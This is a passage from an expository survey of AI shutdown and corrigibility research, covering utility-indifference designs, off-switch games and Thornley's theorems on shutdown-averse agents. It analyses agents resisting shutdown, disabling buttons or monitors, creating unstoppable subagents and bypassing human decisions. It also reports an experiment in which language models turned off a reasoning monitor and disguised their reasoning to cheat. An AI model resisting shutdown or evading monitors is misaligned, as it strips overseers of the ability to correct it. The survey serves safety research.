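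Holtman's larger change concerns the agent's incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. The 2015 model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman places the reward function inside the world, where the agent can edit or lose it, and has the agent judge future versions of itself by its current reward function.

Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 and a proper shutdown is worth 3 under the shutdown function S, so the correction is 10 − 3 = 7. If the agent edits S so that its later self shuts down badly, that shutdown is worth only 1 under the original S. The correction stays at 7 because it is calculated for an agent that follows the original S. After a press, the edited agent would therefore get 1 + 7 = 8 instead of 10. As long as there is some chance of a press, the agent has a reason to leave S alone.

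This does not protect the brake. If the brake fails, even an agent that follows S perfectly will shut down badly, so the correction rises to cancel the loss. In a similar simulation, the agent would not give up a single car to prevent a breakdown that would later stop it from making electric cars. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward function whenever an agent following S from that point could not reach some minimum value. The penalty is the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this penalty, the agent in the one-day factory repairs the brake and builds the faster line, for a total of 23.

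Holtman also tried applying only 90 per cent of the correction. The agent then stopped building production lines that ignored the button, but it began to lobby for delay. Armstrong and O'Rourke's small fix has the same form and might have the same side effect on a smaller scale.

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like a follower of the adjusted normal function before the button is pressed, and exactly like a follower of S afterwards. The proof's main assumption is that the agent's best options always include one that leaves its reward function intact. An outsider can break this assumption by offering a bribe. In one simulation, a visiting cat offered the agent extra petrol cars to delete the correction, and the agent accepted an offer of six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe had to reach 5,006 cars. But an agent with a very high penalty might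 devote enormous resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and would be easy to blackmail.

The first version of the proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent holds. If this assumption fails, the agent has a reason to build a device that detects an agent running on S alone and sabotages its work. The device would never go off, because the real agent runs on the combined function, but it would lower the value that the correction subtracts, which would raise the agent's total. Holtman removes this incentive with a revised correction that does not need the assumption.

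Meeting the demands that the agent neither prevent nor cause a button press depends on engineering. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when interfering with it reduced a step's production by 1 per cent, was indifferent when interfering had no effect on production, and pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised production by 1 per cent. Holtman suggests making interference require more effort. For example, the agent could function normally only while it receives encrypted permission messages from the operators, so that disabling the button would mean breaking the encryption or stealing the key.

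The added penalty only partly covers new agents. It keeps the agent from building an unstoppable subagent that makes whole petrol cars, but the agent might still build one that makes only petrol engines, since S counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because their own plans may change. This is plausible but unproven, and it would give the agent control over its subagents without ensuring that the operators have it.

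### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson avoids the need to compensate an agent after a press. The agent first gets a free way to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown. It then gets a reward for not using it. The construction has four steps:

1. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them.
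2. For each action, the agent estimates how well the original goal would go if it took the action and refused all updates.
3. It receives this estimate as an immediate reward for choosing the action, whether or not it refuses, and it gives no weight to later rewards.
4. It receives a small bonus, δ, for choosing the version that accepts.

In the factory example, an agent that can refuse a shutdown without penalty gains nothing by lobbying. Its estimates for the three plans are 20, 19 and 24. If δ is 0.1, building the line and accepting a shutdown scores 24.1, so the agent chooses this option and stops at noon if asked. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* had already suggested setting the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. Hudson extends the idea to every action and every kind of update.

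Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the proper channels. This definition is narrower than the four demands for corrigibility. Hudson's main theorem is that the construction turns any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself into a corrigible one. Until the first update request, an agent with the new goal also achieves the original goal as well as an agent with the original goal would, provided that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has.

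One of the four 2015 demands that Hudson thinks the design meets directly is that the agent not prevent a press of the shutdown button. A footnote gives a familiar exception, which is that the agent has no strict reason to avoid preventing a press when doing so requires no sacrifice. The agent also won't repair the shutdown mechanism unless its original goal gives it a reason to. Hudson leaves it to whoever writes that goal to make the shutdown itself safe.

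The agent's incentive to keep the new goal is weak too. It estimates value as if an agent with the new goal will go on to pursue the original one. If it could switch back without losing anything in the process, it would expect the same value whether or not it switched. This resembles the problem that Armstrong and O'Rourke found with deleting C.

An extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and penalises it for creating agents that do not accept updates or do not pass this trait on. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one. In the 2015 model, the correction cancelled even enormous penalties in S, but this penalty is not cancelled because it applies when the agent creates the new system. The proof assumes that the designers already have a complete list of the actions to penalise. Hudson does not provide this list, but suggests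 that for now it could cover training a neural network on a goal that resists updates.

Hudson tested the construction on small neural networks in grid worlds. In one test, the agent had to cross a tile that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time, but it could refuse the signal or press a button to disable the tile. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one layout and 92 per cent in another, close to the highest rate possible. None of the four other training methods reached 10 per cent. Agents that could not refuse disabled the tile instead in 63 and 80 per cent of runs.

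In a second test, picking certain fruit could trigger an update that changed which fruit the agent picked afterwards. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95 to 98 per cent of updates, depending on how much fruit there was. A large reward for accepting worked about as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce.

A third experiment gave three language models coding problems that they could solve only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning, and the models were told that it would shut them down if it caught them cheating. When they could turn the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost zero. This is weak evidence for the construction, because the new prompt explicitly instructed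 the models not to disable the monitor. It also omitted the earlier instruction to avoid getting caught, which may explain why attempts to disguise their reasoning fell.

### Investing as if shutdown were impossible

All three designs choose the faster assembly line, the plan with the lowest expected profit. Thornley objects that agents built to Armstrong's and Holtman's designs would invest as if nobody could shut them down. The correction also makes the value of a shutdown depend on what else the agent could have done. This violates Option Set Independence, the condition in Thornley's theorems that a preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.

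Holtman's simulations include examples of the investment problem. An agent that knew the press would come at the end of the sixth step gave up that step's production to build a better petrol line, which it never used. It also passed up an improvement that would have raised its output of electric cars from 10 to 20 per step for the rest of the factory's life, because 20 electric cars are worth no more than 10 petrol cars before the press.

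Holtman accepts this waste for the sake of safety. The amount depends on how often people press the button. In the one-day factory, building the line is still the better plan if the chance of a press is below 0.4. An agent whose operators rarely stop it would therefore waste little, but one due for regular updates or replacement could waste a lot.

Besides wasting money, such an agent may build machines that ignore the button, as in the 2015 paper's construction example. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that utility indifference is safe under certain conditions, including that the agent's earlier actions never prevent it from obeying later and that caution has no downside. An agent that has to pay for a brake repair does not meet the last condition.

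Hudson's performance guarantee does not answer the objection, because it compares results only up to the first request for an update, and the losses from a bad investment come later. The definition of a corrigible goal even requires this kind of investment. An agent that built less because it expected to be shut down would build more if its goal were certain to survive, so its goal would not count as corrigible. Designers who want more caution would have to write it into the original goal, for example by penalizing long commitments whether or not anyone presses the button.

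## The off-switch game and deference under uncertainty

Designs based on indifference compensate an agent for being shut down, so that shutdown leaves it no worse off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its shutdown button. Their agent tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. If the human reaches for the button, the agent has evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

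The off-switch game builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. In a CIRL game, a human and a robot share one utility function, which the human knows and the robot has to infer. Many later papers call these "assistance games".

### The game and its theorem

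The robot is considering a single action and doesn't know whether the human would like the result. It can act at once without asking the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The human knows what the action is worth to her, although she couldn't write down her whole utility function.

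Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational human would allow the action if it was worth +10 and press the switch if it was worth −10. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot defers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for a robot than acting on its own or switching itself off. Let U be the value of the action. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so the robot gets the larger of U and 0. On average, this is at least as much as it would get by acting, which yields U, or by switching itself off, which yields 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly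 better than both.

The result holds even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good. If the probability of +10 is 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. The robot still defers, but it gains much less by doing so.

This is a stronger incentive than indifference provides. In the original example, the robot expects 6 with a working off switch and only 2 without one, so it would give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working. The indifferent agents in the factory would give up nothing to maintain their shutdown equipment for its own sake.

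The incentive exists because the human's decision depends on the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that might be struck by lightning. If a random event had a 40 per cent chance of shutting the robot down, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

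0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The robot's own best guess, that the action is good, has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so it defers only to a human who is wrong less often than that. If it were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, it would stop deferring once the human's error rate passed 1 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a human who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

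σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the rate at which this probability rises with U. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if corrections, meaning decisions that go against its best guess, came at random. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is less certain and when the human's decisions follow the value of the action more closely.

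Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but it would then be less useful. In the paper's numerical examples, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty lowered that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a normal distribution and allow any pattern of human error. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Deferring is better than acting when the expected harm that the human prevents is greater than the expected benefit that she blocks.

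The kind of error therefore matters as well as the rate. Suppose an overcautious operator stops every bad action but also 70 per cent of good ones. In the example, she prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 but blocks an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2, so the robot bypasses her. A careless operator who allows every good action and stops only one bad action in ten prevents an expected loss of just 0.4, but she blocks no gain, so the robot defers to her. This is awkward for safety, because people supervising a new and powerful system would probably want to be cautious.

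### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem is about the robot's expectations, which may be badly wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey describes a system that knows the formula for the human's reward except for one number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is always worth 1. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

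A system with this error assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system doesn't rate shutting down as better in either case. In 5 per cent of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50. These cases reduce the expected value by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would do better not to use the system at all.

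Shutdown works better if the programmers hard-code it. The human can then order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the button if it can find a way to do so.

Checking the model against human behaviour may not reveal the error. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a system obey orders for a trial period and then act on its own judgement only if its model had predicted those orders well. Carey's counterexample is a system that cannot tell two actions apart. The human always orders the better one, and the system records a perfect prediction every time. After the trial period, the system always performs the worse one, so it would never shut down again if shutting down were the better action.

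A sign error alone is not a reason to reject CIRL, because any design can fail if its code is wrong. But Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button for cases in which other parts of the system had failed. Carey therefore calls for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that can override the rest of the system. Even if its reward function is wrong, the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one.

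### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the human is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

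| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code then has an average payoff of −1 for a user with version 1.0, who refuses, and +2 for a user with version 2.0, who agrees, so the expected payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user then knows the code is modern and agrees only if they have version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. The best strategy therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time.

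Garber and colleagues show that the original theorem still holds if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows. In that case, there is a best strategy in which the AI always defers, even if neither of them knows everything. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI already knows, there is a best strategy in which the AI never defers. This is worrying for very capable systems, which may have more sensors and process information faster than their operators.

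Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In another version of the example, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information lets the pair avoid only the worst outcome, and only if the assistant asks less often. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less.

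Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without reducing the payoff. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change the best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues argue that the best strategies can still be a concern even though they maximise the human's payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything that people care about. In practice, a user who sees the assistant run code without asking also can't easily tell whether it is following the best strategy or has the wrong goal. But the examples are small and chosen to prove a point, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

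Their model also keeps two simplifying assumptions from the original game, that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one decision. In the first example, where the margin is 4, a robot would act without asking even a perfect human if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4. A robot also loses more by being shut down if it could do useful work later.

### When the answer might be misleading

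Neth (2025) examines the principle behind the theorem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

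Designers may not want an agent that satisfies these conditions, or may not be able to build one. They might want it to pay special attention to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Some decision theories allow this by giving up Independence, but agents that follow them sometimes refuse free information because it might be misleading. Agents with imprecise probabilities can also refuse free information. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent would at best approximate it. An agent that knows it might update incorrectly can have good reason to turn down information.

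Neth also shows that deference can fail even when all of Good's conditions hold. He adapts an example from Russell in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel and its average value is then 45.

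Suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Deferring is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which drops below 40 when ε is greater than about 1.2 per cent. Rob then books the hotel without asking. A more confident Rob would do so at an even lower error rate, and for any rate above zero there is some level of confidence at which he would stop deferring.

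This does not contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers must obey the human's decision as well as learn from it. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then do as he liked, listening would never be worse than booking at once. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book the hotel even if she said no. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) raises a separate difficulty about learning. A human action may be the best choice under both of its candidate goals, so seeing it can leave the robot unsure which goal the human has.

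Neth accepts that it is reasonable for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably wrong, provided that Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down a correct reward function, and writing down correct initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably just as hard. The consequences could also be much worse than an unwanted hotel booking. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would approve, it may go ahead without asking.

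A defender could also say that such failures will be rare. Neth answers that a single failure might be irreversible, and that misleading statements about preferences are too common to ignore. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions cover more systems but prove little.

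His argument undermines the guarantee of deference more than the incentive to defer. In the original example, the robot keeps deferring until the human is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The 1.2 per cent threshold applies to a robot that is already 90 per cent sure and has little to lose if it is wrong. A robot with well-founded doubts about a dangerous action would still have a strong reason to ask.

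### An agent already aimed at human wishes

These doubts may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Suppose the human in the first example errs 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring is worth 5. If the robot could study her preferences until its own error rate was 2 per cent, deciding for itself would be worth 5.8. It would therefore have a reason to disable the switch while it was still uncertain.

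This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Russell's research group at Berkeley. Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot that had correctly learned what people want would no longer need correcting. Critics worry about a robot that has learned all it can and is still wrong because the truth was not among the possibilities it considered. The post gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might accept correction about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

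Giving the robot a wider range of hypotheses would make this less likely, but designers would still have to link those hypotheses to human behaviour correctly. The robot must treat what people do as evidence about what it is trying to maximise. An agent that only wants paperclips learns nothing about the value of paperclips when a human reaches for the off switch. To that agent, the human is just a possible cause of shutdown, like the lightning, so it does better to act before the human can press the switch.

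Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stipulate that the robot aims to maximise the human's utility. Their theorem shows what follows from that aim, but not how to train an agent to have it. This matters for Thorstad's use of the result against Thornley, since a shutdown request is a warning of disaster to an agent only if the agent cares about the kind of disaster that people have in mind. Neth points out that even an agent with roughly the right aim might have an incentive to change people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

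Some later papers keep the game but derive deference from other sources. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask, and needs no built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference strict priority over the task and proves that this works for a single round of the partially observable game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with preferences that violate Completeness.

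## Thornley's three theorems

The off-switch game concerns agents that already aim at what a human wants, but Thornley's 2024 paper on the shutdown problem assumes nothing about an agent's goals. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that meet a short list of conditions, most of which sound sensible. The theorems suggest that an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will act on it, that an agent selective enough to be useful will often have such a preference, and that a patient agent will make sacrifices to satisfy it. Unlike the 2015 theorems, they also cover many agents that don't maximise expected utility.

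### A state with three actions

In the First Theorem, the agent is in a "shutdown-influencing state" with three possible actions. It can leave the button under people's full control (Leave), try to stop them from pressing it (Prevent), or try to bring about a press (Cause). The agent believes that a press has probability f after Prevent, g after Leave and h after Cause, where f < g < h. Either kind of interference may fail, so f can be above 0 and h can be below 1.

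After the agent acts, either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody does and it carries on. The agent's action affects only the probability of a press, not what the agent can expect after a press or without one. Interfering with the button takes no time or materials from its other work.

In the earlier parcel-sorting example, the agent will sort 10 batches if it carries on and 2 if someone presses the button. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to a press if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one.

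| Action | Chance of a press | Chance of sorting 10 batches | Expected batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| Leave | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of batches will choose Prevent. The First Theorem gives the same result without assuming that the agent maximises any expected value.

### The First Theorem: acting on a preference

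The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next timestep. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each of its present actions gives.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care whether anyone presses the button.
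4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other. For example, it is indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
5. Transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance of X.

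Independence implies both the fourth and sixth conditions. The theorem does not assume Completeness, so it also applies to agents with preferential gaps. Thorstad points out that some theorists reject Backward Induction, Transitivity or Option Set Independence as requirements of rational choice, but he grants all three and disputes only the condition about button manipulation.

The theorem concerns an agent that meets the six conditions and is in a shutdown-influencing state. If the agent prefers what it expects if the shutdown button isn't pressed to what it expects if the button is pressed, it will reliably choose Prevent. Thornley calls such an agent "shutdown-averse". If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably choose Cause, and he calls it "shutdown-seeking".

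To see why, suppose the parcel sorter prefers sorting 10 batches to sorting 2. A trajectory includes the agent's past actions, so the 10-batch and 2-batch outcomes each have three versions, one for each action the agent could have taken. The proof then takes five steps.

1. The three versions of the 10-batch outcome differ only in what the agent did about the button. By the third and fourth conditions, the agent is indifferent between them. The same is true of the three versions of the 2-batch outcome.
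2. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers 10 batches to 2 after one of the actions, it does so after all of them.
3. Take the versions in which the agent chose Leave. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a 0.9 chance of sorting 10 batches to a 0.7 chance.
4. The agent can't actually get the 0.9 chance by choosing Leave. But by the first step and the fourth condition, it is indifferent between that lottery and the matching one in which it chose Prevent. By Transitivity, it therefore prefers a 0.9 chance after Prevent to a 0.7 chance after Leave. The same reasoning puts Prevent above Cause.
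5. By Backward Induction, these are the lotteries that the agent believes its actions will give it, so it prefers Prevent to both alternatives. Option Set Independence ensures that these preferences hold when all three actions are available. Since the agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, it chooses Prevent every time.

To prove the half about Cause, one starts with the opposite preference and runs the same argument.

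The proof does not depend on the size of the preference. An agent that would sort one extra parcel by staying on chooses Prevent as reliably as one that would lose a whole day's work if shut down, because the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button in this state. Better Chances also implies that an agent with no preference between the outcomes with and without a press has no preference among the three actions. It might still choose Prevent, so designers would have to give it some further reason to choose Leave.

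### The Second Theorem: discriminating agents

The First Theorem would be harmless if useful agents had no preferences about when they shut down, but the Second Theorem limits how often agents can lack such preferences. It applies to agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers any improved version of either one to the other, and it prefers either one to any worsened version of the other.

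Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. Suppose the agent prefers X+ to X. By Transitivity, it ranks X+ at least as high as Y. If it also ranked Y at least as high as X+, then it would rank X at least as high as X+, because it is indifferent between X and Y. This contradicts its preference for X+ over X, so it must prefer X+ to Y. The other three cases work the same way.

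In a later post, Thornley gives a version with only three trajectories. An agent whose job is to make money prefers a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to a long one in which it makes $1. If it is indifferent between some short trajectory and the long one with $1, it prefers the long one with $2 to the short one. If it is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and the long one with $2, it prefers the short one to the long one with $1. So in at least one of the two comparisons, it has a preference between trajectories of different lengths. The agent can avoid this only if it doesn't care whether it makes $1 or $2, which would make it bad at making money.

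The 2024 paper gives a larger example, in which an agent's job is to discover facts. The agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. The six short trajectories and six long ones make 36 pairs, each with one short and one long trajectory. The agent can be indifferent between a given short trajectory and at most one long one, because it ranks all the long ones differently. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six pairs and must have one in at least 30.

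For instance, an agent that cares only about the number of facts prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs, prefers the short one in 15, and is indifferent in the six where the numbers are equal. Real choices are unlikely to be so evenly split, since an agent that runs for longer can usually discover more.

Thornley concludes that there is a trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. With n levels of success at each length, there are n² pairs of one short and one long trajectory, and an agent that distinguishes all n levels can lack a preference in at most n of them. With 100 levels, that is 1 per cent of the pairs. An agent that noticed only whether it had discovered any facts could be indifferent in 26 of the original 36 pairs, which are the one where neither trajectory has any facts and the 25 where both have at least one. But it would also be indifferent between discovering one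 fact and discovering five, so it couldn't be trusted to discover five if discovering one was easier.

Thornley admits that the example is too neat. A useful agent needs many preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it doesn't need a perfect ranking. The theorem also counts pairs of trajectories, and how often an agent would interfere with its button depends on which of those pairs it has to choose between. That is presumably why Thornley says only that the two theorems together "suggest" that useful agents will often interfere. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* informally reaches a similar conclusion, that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent implies incomplete preferences.

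### The Third Theorem: patient agents

In practice, interfering with a shutdown button usually takes resources. An agent that spends an hour disabling its button loses an hour of work, which gives it what Thornley calls a "resource-preserving reason" to leave the button alone. The Third Theorem shows why this reason may not be enough to keep the agent from interfering.

In the theorem, each timestep has a utility, which represents how far the agent achieves its goal in that timestep. For the fact-finding agent, this could be the number of facts it discovers. The notation ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent discovers 6 facts in the first timestep and 2 in the second, and that someone presses the button in the third.

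The theorem again assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. It adds Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that have the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. It also assumes that the agent has some patience, meaning that in at least one case it would give up something now for a larger gain later, and would refuse a gain now that led to a larger loss later.

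Suppose, for example, that the agent prefers ⟨30, 80, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩, and prefers ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨70, 20, shutdown⟩. An agent that adds up the facts has both preferences, because the totals are 110, 100 and 90. An agent that discounts the future also has them if it values a fact in the second timestep at more than two thirds of a fact in the first.

Now compare ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩ with ⟨50, shutdown⟩, where the press comes one timestep earlier. By Completeness, there are three cases:

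- **The agent prefers to keep running.** It then prefers ⟨30, 80, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩, and ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨30, 80, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 20 facts in the first timestep to avoid the early press.
- **The agent prefers the early shutdown.** It then prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩, and ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨70, 20, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨70, 20, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 20 facts in the first timestep to bring about the early press.
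- **The agent is indifferent.** Both results follow, since a preference combined with indifference still gives a preference.

So in all three cases the agent would make a sacrifice to influence when it shuts down. Indifference between the two original trajectories doesn't prevent this, because it disappears as soon as the later timestep gets better or worse.

The same proof works for any numbers for which the agent is patient in this sense. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. If it stands to gain 30 extra facts in the second timestep, an agent that values later facts in full would give up any number fewer than 30 in the first, while one that values them at half would give up any number fewer than 15. Thornley sees a trade-off between patience and shutdownability, because impatient agents are generally less useful.

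In Thornley's own example, the agent is indifferent between shutting down at once and spending one more timestep discovering nothing before it shuts down. He suggests that even a barely useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts in the second timestep to discovering 50 in the first. Such an agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, and it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩ because the extra timestep adds nothing. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up all 50 facts in the first timestep to prevent shutdown in the second. This requires little patience, since an agent that valued later facts only half as much would still make the trade (half of 101 is 50.5).

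These examples compare outcomes that are certain, but real agents usually have to give something up to change the probabilities of outcomes. In an example from Thornley's later post, an agent that leaves its button alone earns 1 unit in the first timestep and has a 0.1 chance of surviving to earn 2 more. If it blocks the button, it earns nothing in the first timestep but has a 0.9 chance of earning the 2 units. Leaving the button alone has an expected total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and blocking it has an expected total of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises its expected total will block the button.

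The Third Theorem does not cover that choice, because none of its conditions concern how the agent weighs probabilities. It also leaves out how much the agent would lose by interfering with the button. An agent that would give up 50 facts to stay on will leave the button alone if disabling it would take time in which the agent could discover 200. Holtman's encrypted permission messages were meant to increase this loss. The theorem shows that designers who rely on the loss to deter interference would have to keep increasing it as their agents become more patient and have more to gain.

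### Which conditions a useful agent could break

Thornley uses the theorems to guide the design of agents, as part of a project he calls "constructive decision theory". This project studies how people want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way, whereas decision theorists usually study how people choose or how a rational agent would choose. A designer might therefore accept an agent that some philosophers would call irrational, if it was useful and safe.

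Two of the conditions seem essential to a useful agent. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one timestep ahead. An agent that violated Better Chances might turn down a better chance of what it wanted when taking it had no downside.

Thornley thinks a useful agent could perhaps violate Transitivity or the condition on indifference-shifted lotteries, but he finds it hard to see how this would make the agent safer. The proof of the First Theorem uses these conditions to extend the agent's preference from one version of an outcome to another. Without them, the proof no longer shows that the agent will choose Prevent, but nothing makes the agent choose Leave.

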